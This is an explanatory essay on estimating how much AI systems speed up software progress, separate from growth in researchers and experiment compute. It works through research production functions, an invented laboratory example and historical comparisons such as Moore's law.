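# Separating AI's contribution to software progress from growth in researchers and experiment compute

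## Software progress and the inputs that produce it

AI systems such as the language models behind chatbots improve for two broad reasons. Companies train them with more computing power, or "compute", and researchers find better algorithms and training data that get more capability out of each unit of compute. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. It requires people to come up with and judge ideas, and compute to test them. In the last few years, AI systems have also begun to help by writing code, launching experiments and analysing the results. How much they speed up the research matters a lot, because AI that improves AI could in principle accelerate its own progress. The effect is hard to measure because AI companies have also been hiring researchers and buying chips, which would advance software even without AI's help.

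### Efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the computation used in the final runs that produce a released model. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition.

Suppose a laboratory needs 12 million chip-hours to train a model of a certain quality. Its researchers then find a better way to filter the training data, and the same quality now takes 4 million. Algorithmic efficiency, A, has tripled. If the laboratory keeps using 12 million chip-hours, it gets a model that would have needed 36 million under the old recipe. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore 36 million chip-hours. If it also doubles its training compute to 24 million chip-hours,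 effective compute rises to 72 million, but only the factor of three is software progress. If A triples in one year, its continuous yearly growth rate, g_A, is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

Real rates are in this region, with wide error bars. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers more of the training process and gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty.

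These estimates include some gains that are not efficiency in the everyday sense. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case that the Epoch essay describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so by their accounting A rises about thirtyfold. But distillation alone does not let a laboratory train a model better than the best one it already has.

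### What researchers do with experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computation used to test research ideas. It excludes final training runs and the running of AI assistants. A laboratory uses it to try an idea on a small model, repeat the test on larger ones, search for good settings, and run ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see whether it mattered.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the unusually full logs that the French laboratory Kyutai kept while building Moshi, a speech model. Excluding the fairly standard language model at Moshi's base, 71% of the compute went to design and tuning, almost 14% to debugging and failed runs, 11% to ablations and safety analyses, and less than 4% to training the final models. Novel work took proportionally more compute: the main model used about 40 times as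 much in total as its final training run, compared with 6.5 times for the standard language model.

Moshi is an extreme case, but other developers also use most of their compute outside final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that development took 82% of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and final runs took the rest. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The remaining spending is not all for experiments, since it also pays for synthetic training data and for models that are never released. These companies' figures are also shares of spending rather than of computation. Chips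 sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation.

Researchers run experiments instead of just reasoning out the answer largely because ideas that work on small models often fail on big ones. The Epoch essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only on larger models. For example, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2.

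People are just as necessary, and good ones get more out of the same compute. They can stop a hopeless run early, design a test that answers the question on a smaller model, or see that an experiment is not worth running. AI systems now do part of this work, but Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that people there still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI also said that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026. Either AI agents taking over routine work or an increase in chips per researcher would produce such a record.

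### The research production function

To sort out such cases economists use a production function, a formula that relates what goes into research to what comes out. The version here goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

improvement in A per year = R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is research effort, a single index that combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β), which is often easier to think with. (A constant that fixes the units is left out.)

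The exponent λ describes crowding. Doubling the effort in a given year doubles the improvement if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because some teams duplicate each other's work or chase the same few promising ideas.

The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, the same effort brings the same percentage growth however far the field has come. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort brings. Economists have found β above zero in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

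The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research, the percentage gain in A that a one percent gain in cumulative research effort brings in the long run. Doubling cumulative effort doubles A when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why forecasters care whether r is above 1. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and thinking were the only input that counted, progress would accelerate without limit when r is above 1 and tail off when r is below it. Epoch adds that experiments probably count too, in which case this simple model overstates the case for runaway progress.

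So it matters how people and compute combine into R. The simplest choice is a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a fixed power:

R = (U · L)^α · E^(1−α)

Here L is the number of human researchers, E is experiment compute, and U is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the researchers' output. The exponents are constant, α for labour and 1−α for compute. With α = 0.5, doubling either the number of researchers or the experiment compute raises R by 41%.

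A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is more general because it lets the analyst set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

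Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much fixed compute could limit software progress if compute and research labour are complements. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. If the same elasticity applied to labour and compute in AI research, with equal weight on the two inputs and compute held fixed, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. The ceiling rises to roughly thirty times at an elasticity of about 0.83, and there is no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is 1.

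For modest changes, though, the choice of formula hardly matters. Doubling labour multiplies R by 1.38 at the manufacturing value and by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas, but increasing labour a hundredfold multiplies R by about 4 and 10 respectively.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes the most direct attempt, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and how strongly the companies shifted towards compute in response should show how well it replaces people. The paper's first estimate is 2.6, which indicates that the two are strong substitutes. Its second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest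 models, and such experiments become more expensive as models grow. This estimate is −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

The data are not enough to determine which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's later finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in the same year.

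Forethought has a different objection to the second version. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen for a decade. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. The argument has some merit, but growth in research staff over the same decade could have made up for a real shortage of experiments.

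### Capability is not efficiency

All of this requires a measure of research output, but no one can observe A directly. Outsiders see only how well models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, models all score near the top.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different tests. Each model gets a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model whose index value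 rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 25% to 72% on one benchmark, but only from 39% to 59% on another of the same difficulty. Epoch estimates all these values together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute.

The scale's units are arbitrary because Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A ten-point difference should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the shape of the curve Epoch fits. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, and any claim that progress has sped up depends on the distances.

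A rise in the index is also not the same thing as a rise in A. If a laboratory keeps its recipe exactly as it is and trains a model with ten times the compute, the new model will score higher, and efficiency will not have moved. In the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a straight line:

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

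The slope k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a recipe but differ in compute, so better software does not explain the differences between them.

On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Growth in b accounts for about 0.30 of that. At the average slope of 0.168, this means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The remaining 0.25 is close to the gain expected at the same slope if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the long-run trend that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

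The sixfold figure is uncertain because the same benchmark scores can give very different estimates of software progress, depending on which model family supplies the slope. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives fourfold a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Ho and colleagues also looked for changes in the rate of progress and found one in April 2024, after which the best models improved at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. This acceleration may not be real, since the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. If it is real, its cause is unclear. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are an obvious candidate, but the acceleration came several months before their rise. AI labour is also an unlikely cause, since Whitfill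 and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, though they call 2024 borderline. Staff and chips, meanwhile, were growing quickly both before and after April 2024.

The trend in software progress does not by itself show how much AI contributed. If progress speeds up, the cause could be AI, more researchers or more compute. AI may also be contributing when progress stays constant, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, maintaining the same rate takes more effort every year, and AI may be supplying part of that effort.

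## A worked example: how input growth can hide or imitate AI's contribution

The research production function converts growth in researchers and experiment compute into an expected rate of software progress. If actual progress is faster, AI is one possible explanation. It is easy to make mistakes when subtracting expected progress from actual progress to estimate AI's contribution, so it helps to try the method first on an invented laboratory where the right answer is known.

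### Why constant progress needs growing effort

In its growth form, the function is g_A = R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

ln(g_A) = λ·ln(R) − β·ln(A)

The yearly change in the logarithm of a quantity is its continuous growth rate. The change in ln(R) is therefore g_R, the growth rate of research effort, and the change in ln(A) is g_A itself:

d ln(g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

The left side is the rate at which software progress speeds up or slows down. Growth in effort pushes it up, and progress already made pulls it down, because the easier ideas are gone. When the two terms are equal, progress continues at a constant rate:

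g_A = (λ/β)·g_R = r·g_R

In the steady state, g_A equals r·g_R, and g_A always returns to that value. If g_A is higher, the second term of the equation is larger and progress slows, while if g_A is lower, progress speeds up. A laboratory that keeps its staff and chips constant has a g_R of zero, so its rate of software progress gradually falls toward zero.

A laboratory also settles into the steady state faster when its research effort grows faster, because small gaps close at a yearly rate of λ·g_R. With λ = 0.5, half of a gap would remain after 35 years in an industry where effort grows 4% a year. In AI, where effort has grown far faster, half of a gap closes in a year or two.

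Cunningham and colleagues derive the same steady state without assuming that λ and β are constant. They assume only that the rate of progress is roughly constant. They do not expect the result to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development, which is when people most want to use it.

### Weighing researchers against compute

R is an index that nobody can observe, but under one assumption its growth rate follows from spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 55% of its research budget on people and 45% on experiment compute. Hiring 1% more people then costs 0.55% of the budget, and buying 1% more compute costs 0.45%. If the laboratory is minimising its costs, the last dollar brings the same amount of research effort whichever input it buys, since otherwise the managers would move money from one to the other. The extra people and the extra compute must therefore raise R in the ratio 55 to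 45. If 1% more of both raises R by 1%, then the people account for 0.55% and the compute for 0.45%. So the growth rate of effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending:

g_R = 0.55·g_L + 0.45·g_E

The assumption that 1% more of every input raises R by exactly 1% is harmless, because λ can absorb any departure from it. Cost minimisation is a stronger assumption. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company gets its spending wrong, its budget reflects what its managers believe each input is worth rather than its true value. And if a laboratory wants more chips at the going price but cannot get them, compute deserves more weight than its share of spending.

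The values 0.55 and 0.45 are exponents that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed for AI research, not measurements of any company's budget. Two analyses of Anthropic have since adopted them, Kwa (2026), by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The weights matter little when the inputs grow at similar rates. If researchers and compute both triple, effort triples however the weight is split between them. Cunningham and colleagues assume roughly this in their own calibration.

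### A laboratory without AI

The invented laboratory starts with 100 researchers and enough compute for 1,000 experiments of a standard size. Each year the number of researchers doubles and the compute triples, so a year later it has 200 researchers and can run 3,000 experiments. AI does none of the research. As continuous rates these are 0.693 and 1.099, so the growth rate of effort is:

g_R = 0.55 × 0.693 + 0.45 × 1.099 = 0.876

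In everyday terms, research effort grows 2.4-fold a year. More people would raise it 1.46-fold on their own, and more compute 1.64-fold.

Spending data can give the same answer if they are adjusted for input prices. Suppose salaries stay flat while compute gets a third cheaper each year. The laboratory's spending on people doubles, and so does its spending on compute, because it buys three times as much at two-thirds of the price. Total spending doubles, but effort grows 2.4-fold. For such data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest subtracting the growth rate of input prices from that of spending. They know of no ready-made price index for AI research, which would have to combine the falling price of compute with salaries that don't fall.

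Algorithmic efficiency, A, has tripled each year for a long time. The return to research, r, is therefore 1.099 / 0.876, or about 1.25. If λ = 0.5, β must be about 0.4. Every tripling of A reduces the growth that a given effort produces by 35%, and every 2.4-fold increase in effort raises growth by 55%. These effects cancel (0.65 × 1.55 ≈ 1), so the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year.

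### Slower hiring and constant progress

Suppose hiring slows, so that the number of researchers grows 1.2-fold a year instead of doubling, while compute and A both still triple. Someone looking only at the rate of software progress would see no change, and might naturally conclude that AI is not contributing.

But human researchers and compute now supply only 0.55 × 0.182 + 0.45 × 1.099 = 0.595 of the 0.876 that constant threefold progress requires. If AI makes up the rest, the researchers' effective labour must still be doubling each year. Their number grows only 1.2-fold, so researcher uplift, U, must be growing 2/1.2 = 1.67-fold a year. After three years, the average researcher gets as much done as 4.6 researchers would without AI, but a graph of software progress would show the same steady tripling as before.

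If we wrongly take a constant rate of progress as evidence against an AI contribution, waiting is unlikely to reveal the mistake soon. Without AI, the slower hiring would eventually reduce progress to 2.1-fold a year, but only gradually, because the laboratory keeps the researchers it already has. With λ = 0.5, the annual rate would still be 2.7-fold after one year and 2.4-fold after three. Estimates of software progress are far too rough to distinguish 2.7 from 3.0, so for a year or more a laboratory whose AI is transforming its research could look just like one whose AI does nothing.

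### Faster compute growth and no AI

Input growth can just as easily be mistaken for a contribution from AI. Suppose the original laboratory still doubles its researchers each year and gets no help from AI, but its experiment compute grows sixfold a year instead of threefold. Effort then grows at 0.55 × 0.693 + 0.45 × 1.792 = 1.188. With r = 1.25, the steady-state growth rate is 1.49, so A's growth approaches about 4.4-fold a year. With λ = 0.5, A's growth reaches 3.5-fold a year after one year and 3.8-fold after two.

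Progress has accelerated without any contribution from AI. An outsider who sees the acceleration but doesn't know about the additional chips would still believe that compute is tripling. Once progress reaches its new rate, they would calculate that researcher uplift is growing 1.76-fold a year. That is faster than in the laboratory with slow hiring, where AI was responsible for the uplift but progress did not accelerate.

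Outsiders are prone to this error because companies announce better models in public, but seldom say how much compute they use for experiments.

### A single doubling of effective labour

In the slow-hiring laboratory, AI's help kept growing. Suppose instead that the original laboratory adopts an AI system that doubles what every researcher gets done but never improves after that. U goes from 1 to 2 and stays there.

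Doubling effective labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Crowding (λ = 0.5) reduces the effect further, so the growth rate of A rises by a factor of 1.46^0.5 = 1.21. A then grows about 3.8-fold a year (3^1.21) instead of threefold.

The gain in speed then fades, because faster progress uses up good ideas sooner while research effort, now at a higher level, still grows only 2.4-fold a year. The usual approximation for small gaps, ln(2)/(λ·g_R), gives a half-life of 1.6 years. For a jump of this size, the closed-form solution to the growth equation in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives an exact half-life of about 1.4 years. After three years, progress is only about 5% faster than it would have been. In the long run, though, A is about 61% higher than it would have been without the AI system, equivalent to a head start of roughly five months.

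The size and length of the jump depend heavily on λ, which nobody knows well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research average λ = 1.4. With that value and the same r, the jump would be 71% instead of 21%, but half of it would be gone in less than five months. The final gain in A would be the same.

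People who talk about AI "doubling" research can therefore mean different things. Kwa separates researcher uplift from the overall speedup of research and development, and calculates that uplift must reach about 3.5 before the overall speed doubles. Compute growth does not count towards that doubling. The calculation in effect treats progress as proportional to effort (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5, uplift would have to reach about 12 to double the rate of software progress, and the doubling would be brief.

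### Solving for researcher uplift

With AI included, labour in the production function is U·L, and its growth rate is g_U + g_L. Writing α for labour's weight, the steady-state equation becomes:

g_A = r·[α·(g_U + g_L) + (1−α)·g_E]

Rearranging it gives the growth of uplift as a residual, meaning whatever remains after subtracting the known inputs:

g_U = [g_A/r − α·g_L − (1−α)·g_E] / α

For the laboratory with slow hiring, this gives (0.876 − 0.100 − 0.494)/0.55 = 0.51, which is the correct growth rate of 1.67-fold a year.

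If the rate of progress is itself changing, the steady-state formula leaves something out. Solving the full growth equation for g_R adds one term:

g_U = [g_A/r + (1/λ)·d ln(g_A)/dt − α·g_L − (1−α)·g_E] / α

Suppose the original laboratory's researchers still double and its compute still triples, but its rate of software progress rises from threefold to 3.5-fold over one year. The steady-state formula, applied to the average rate during that year, gives uplift growth of only 1.12-fold. The full formula gives 1.80-fold if λ = 0.5 and 1.42-fold if λ = 1. The steady-state figure is so low because accelerating to a new rate takes much more effort than continuing at it.

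The extra term is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on the change in a growth rate, which is much harder to measure than the growth rate itself. The formula then divides that change by α·λ, which is 0.275 in this example. If an analyst's figure for g_A at the end of the year is 10% too high, this term alone inflates the estimate of uplift growth by a factor of 1.4. A long record of steady progress doesn't help to estimate λ, because in the steady state only the ratio λ/β affects the outcome. Estimating λ and β separately requires data from a period when input growth changed, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that it takes at least four measurements of A, or more if the data are noisy.

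Both versions of the formula give the growth of uplift rather than its level. In the laboratory that adopted AI once, the correct residual is zero in every later year, even though AI still doubles every researcher's output. To get the level, an analyst has to add up the growth from a date when U was 1, which also adds up the errors in the growth estimates.

### How much depends on r

The original laboratory has no AI, and with r = 1.25 the formula correctly gives a residual of zero. With r = 1.0, the same data give a residual of (1.099 − 0.876)/0.55 = 0.405, which would imply that AI's uplift grows 1.5-fold a year. Over three years, this compounds to 3.4-fold, entirely because of a small error in r. With r = 1.5, AI instead appears to reduce researchers' productivity by 23% a year.

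The actual uncertainty about r is much wider than this. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues cite have central values from 1.2 to 1.9, and the narrowest of the three 90% intervals runs from about 0.73 to 2.09. The formula for the laboratory without AI gives uplift that more than triples each year if r is 0.73, and uplift that nearly halves each year if r is 2.09.

An analyst can avoid much of this by estimating r from the same laboratory at an earlier time, using the same measure of A, because many errors then cancel. Suppose that A was really growing tenfold a year and the analyst's measure picked up only the threefold part, both before and after hiring slowed. The true r would be 2.63 instead of 1.25, but g_A/r would still be 0.876, and the residual would still be 1.67-fold growth a year. The result depends on how the rate of progress compares with its own past, so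 a biased measure can still work if the bias stays the same. An r borrowed from another field, or from a different measure of progress, does not have this advantage.

The earlier period must also be one in which AI did no research. Suppose an analyst estimates r from the years in which the invented laboratory hired slowly and AI was filling the gap. Human researchers and compute grew at 0.595 and A grew at 1.099, so r comes out as 1.099/0.595, or 1.85. With this value the formula returns zero uplift growth for those years, however much AI contributed, because the estimate of r has counted AI's contribution as human research productivity. AI's help would appear in the residual only if it later grew faster than it did in those years, and then only the extra growth would appear.

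Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025, which offers a possible cut-off. An earlier cut-off would more safely exclude AI's contribution, but it would make the comparison with present research less convincing, since r may not stay constant. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits. They also warn that economists have tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year, which is far below the rates in the invented laboratory.

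Even a period without AI can give a wrong estimate of r if input growth had only recently changed. One year after compute growth accelerates to sixfold, the laboratory's A is growing at 1.245 and its effort at 1.188. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.05, although the true r is still 1.25, because progress has not caught up with the faster growth in effort. Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and show that it works well when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

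An analyst also has to check which inputs a published r covers. For the invented laboratory, 1.25 is the return to raising researchers and compute together. If only the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed, the return is 0.55 × 1.25, or 0.69. An analyst who records only the growth in researchers, and credits them with the progress that extra compute made possible, gets 1.099/0.693, or 1.59. In a scenario where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, these last two values for the same laboratory give opposite forecasts, with progress slowing if r is 0.69 and accelerating if it is 1.59.

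Chan and colleagues want the return to labour alone because they are interested in software progress with a roughly fixed stock of chips. They think existing estimates may be too high for that purpose, because compute was growing quickly over the period the data cover and may have caused some of the progress. The estimates could also be too low for other reasons, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training. But even an accurate return to labour alone is the wrong number for the uplift formula. Combining 0.69 with the growth of all inputs would give the laboratory without AI an uplift that grows 3.7-fold a year.

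### Which inputs to count

The residual also depends on what the analyst subtracts. One option is to subtract everything a laboratory uses for research, including the computing power that runs its AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues count this inference compute, alongside human researchers and experiment compute, in their index of research effort. That suits their purpose, which is to learn how much progress a given amount of effort brings, whether people or AI supply it, so that the record of human research can help predict what AI research will achieve.

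Counting inference compute as an input would defeat the purpose of measuring AI's contribution, because AI labour runs on inference compute. Suppose the laboratory with slow hiring, where AI makes up for the missing researchers, now spends 50% of its budget on people, 40% on experiments and 10% on running AI, and that its inference compute grows about thirtyfold a year. Effort from all three inputs then grows at about 0.876, the rate that threefold progress requires, so the residual is zero. It is zero even though AI is doing a rapidly growing share of the work, because the analyst has counted AI as an ordinary input. Thirtyfold growth is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months.

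If AI systems also get more capable, the improvement in what each chip-hour of AI delivers may remain after this subtraction. That improvement is useful to know, but it doesn't measure the difference AI makes to the laboratory. Measuring that difference requires subtracting human researchers and experiment compute, but not inference compute.

| Inputs subtracted | What remains | Question it answers |
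|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | AI's help, plus any change in the growth of experiment compute | Is progress faster than hiring alone would explain? |
| Human researchers and experiment compute | Growth in researcher uplift | How much more does AI help each researcher get done than a year ago? |
| Human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute | Improvement in what AI delivers per chip-hour | Do the laboratory's total resources explain its progress? |

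If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the estimate of r absorbs compute's usual contribution, so subtracting researcher growth alone still leaves a residual of 1.67-fold growth for the laboratory with slow hiring. But this method can mislead when compute growth changes. In the laboratory whose compute grows sixfold, counting only researchers would eventually credit AI with uplift growing 1.28-fold a year, when the true figure is zero. Erdil and colleagues mention experiment compute as an example of an input that studies of software progress can miss in this way.

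Compute for final training runs does not belong among the inputs, because the definition of A already removes its effect on capability and subtracting it from software progress would remove it twice. Deciding which researchers to count is harder. A laboratory's engineers read papers from universities and competitors, so some of its progress comes from people it does not employ. Counting researchers across the whole field would include them, but the field usually grows more slowly than a young company, and the two counts can give very different values of r. Here too, the estimate is safer if the analyst uses the same definition for both periods.

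Tadepalli defines the inputs as labour, which can be human or AI, and R&D compute. Analysts can still measure uplift with this definition if they keep AI labour separate when assigning credit. The definition doesn't settle how to credit compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers more productive. Neither does the uplift formula, because it treats all experiment compute the same, regardless of why the company bought it.

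The main practical obstacle is that outsiders rarely have separate figures for experiment and inference compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute's share of their research spending, which should rise as AI takes over human work. But the share also rises when a company runs more experiments, so the paper recommends combining it with a measure that helps separate inference from training. Without such a breakdown, an analyst can easily count inference as experiment compute and so subtract part of AI's labour. If experiment compute in the slow-hiring laboratory triples, but the only available figure includes inference and shows fourfold growth, the estimate of uplift growth falls from 1.67-fold to 1.32-fold a year.

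## Moore's law and computer chess: research productivity before AI did research

To estimate AI's contribution, an analyst needs a value of r from a time when AI did no research. Economists have records of research effort and progress from such times for computer chips and for the economy as a whole, and there are shorter records for chess programs and a few other kinds of software. Estimates of r from these records range from about 0.25 to 5. Some of this spread reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from choices about how to measure effort and progress, which anyone studying AI also has to make.

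### Eighteen times the effort

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This continuous growth rate of about 35% a year has been very steady since the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research it took to sustain this growth. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the effective number of researchers.

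The economists calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing companies' reported research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is not a headcount, because the spending covers equipment and materials as well as people's time. A company that spends $100 million when that income is $50,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, even if it employs 1,200 people and spends the rest on machines. If its spending later triples while incomes double, the effective number rises by half. The method also gives weaker recruits less weight, because they earn less.

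The 2017 working-paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" combines the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patent records to estimate how much of the conglomerates' research concerned chips. Research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Since chip density kept growing at a steady rate, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in effort would have made density double about every forty days by 2014.

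The research production function also gives a rough estimate of progress without the extra effort. With λ = 1, the value that Bloom and colleagues use, and effort fixed at its 1971 level, growth in chip density would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser over the period instead of about three million times. A graph of chip density doesn't show how much of the growth came from added effort, just as a graph of software progress didn't show AI's help in the invented laboratory with slow hiring.

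Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, measures progress in the American economy as a whole. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

Research productivity fell at similar rates in the two cases, but the returns to research, r, are very different. When progress is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort grows, whether ideas are running out quickly or slowly. Dividing output growth by effort growth gives r, which for chips is 35/6.8, or about 5. For the economy, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by effort growth of 5.15% and get 0.27. A 1% increase in cumulative effort eventually raised chip density by about 5%, but economic productivity by only about a quarter of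 a percent. Each doubling of chip density made research only about 13% less productive, but the annual decline was steep because density doubled so often. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because effort was rising so sharply.

The result also depends on whose research is counted. Research effort rose eightfold in the narrowest industry-wide measure, which uses patents to estimate the share of each firm's research devoted to semiconductors. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, because the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Simple division gives an r of about 7.3 for the industry measure and 2.6 for Intel. An AI laboratory only a few years old is in much the same position as Intel in 1971.

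Dividing by wages would also distort the measure of research effort in AI, because it misses the extra compute that falling prices buy. In the invented laboratory without AI, it would give an r of 1.59 instead of 1.25. Rising pay causes the opposite error. If laboratories bid up the salaries of a small group of specialists, and the analyst divides by the average graduate's income, part of the apparent increase in effort is just higher pay.

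### Ideas, growth and markets

The claim that ideas are getting harder to find has met two kinds of objection, one of which concerns the word "harder". A short reply, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The latest doubling adds vastly more transistors than the first did, so there is no obvious reason it should take the same number of people. Bloom and colleagues largely concede this. They define an idea as whatever raises output by a constant percentage, and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

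The adjustment requires choosing a scale for progress. Erdil and colleagues suggest a scale on which exponential growth in effort should eventually bring exponential growth in output. Algorithmic efficiency, A, meets this criterion, but the Epoch Capabilities Index does not, because a constant percentage gain in efficiency adds a constant number of points to it. Treating the index score as A would make research productivity appear to collapse, only because ten points are a smaller percentage of 150 than of 100.

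The other objection is that something besides finding ideas may be getting harder. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly. If plant breeders kept developing better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, because they hadn't heard of them or didn't want the risk, crop yields would stagnate and the calculation would show a fall in the breeders' research productivity. The essay relies on an early version of a study of American firms and their patents. In that version, the average firm's patents per dollar of research rose by about 50% after 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure of any rise. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per dollar.

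The newer version, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), also finds that patents per unit of research input are increasing. But it doesn't quite support the essay's explanation that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has been fairly steady, while the growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, describes this decline as a drag common to all firms and suggests slower diffusion of ideas, demographic change and regulation as possible causes.

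Patent counts also have weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in intellectual property law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The test for breakthroughs addresses the worry that recent patents are more trivial, but it doesn't account for everything that affects how many patents companies file.

The adjustment needs only the overall relation between effort and growth, so the analyst doesn't have to separate the difficulty of inventing chip designs from the difficulty of getting them into production. If either gets harder, progress slows, and the estimate of r includes both effects. A drag unrelated to research is more of a problem. Suppose research alone would have raised American productivity by 2% a year, but an unrelated drag reduced this to the observed 1.41%. Dividing by the growth of effort would give an r of 0.27, although the return to research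 itself was 0.39. If the drag later went away, growth would rise, and an analyst could mistake the rise for a contribution from AI.

This criticism applies most strongly to the economy-wide figure. Chip density describes the best chips companies can make, however many they sell. Algorithmic efficiency depends even less on the market, since it rises as soon as a laboratory uses a better training method. This is a good reason not to use the economy's very low r for AI research.

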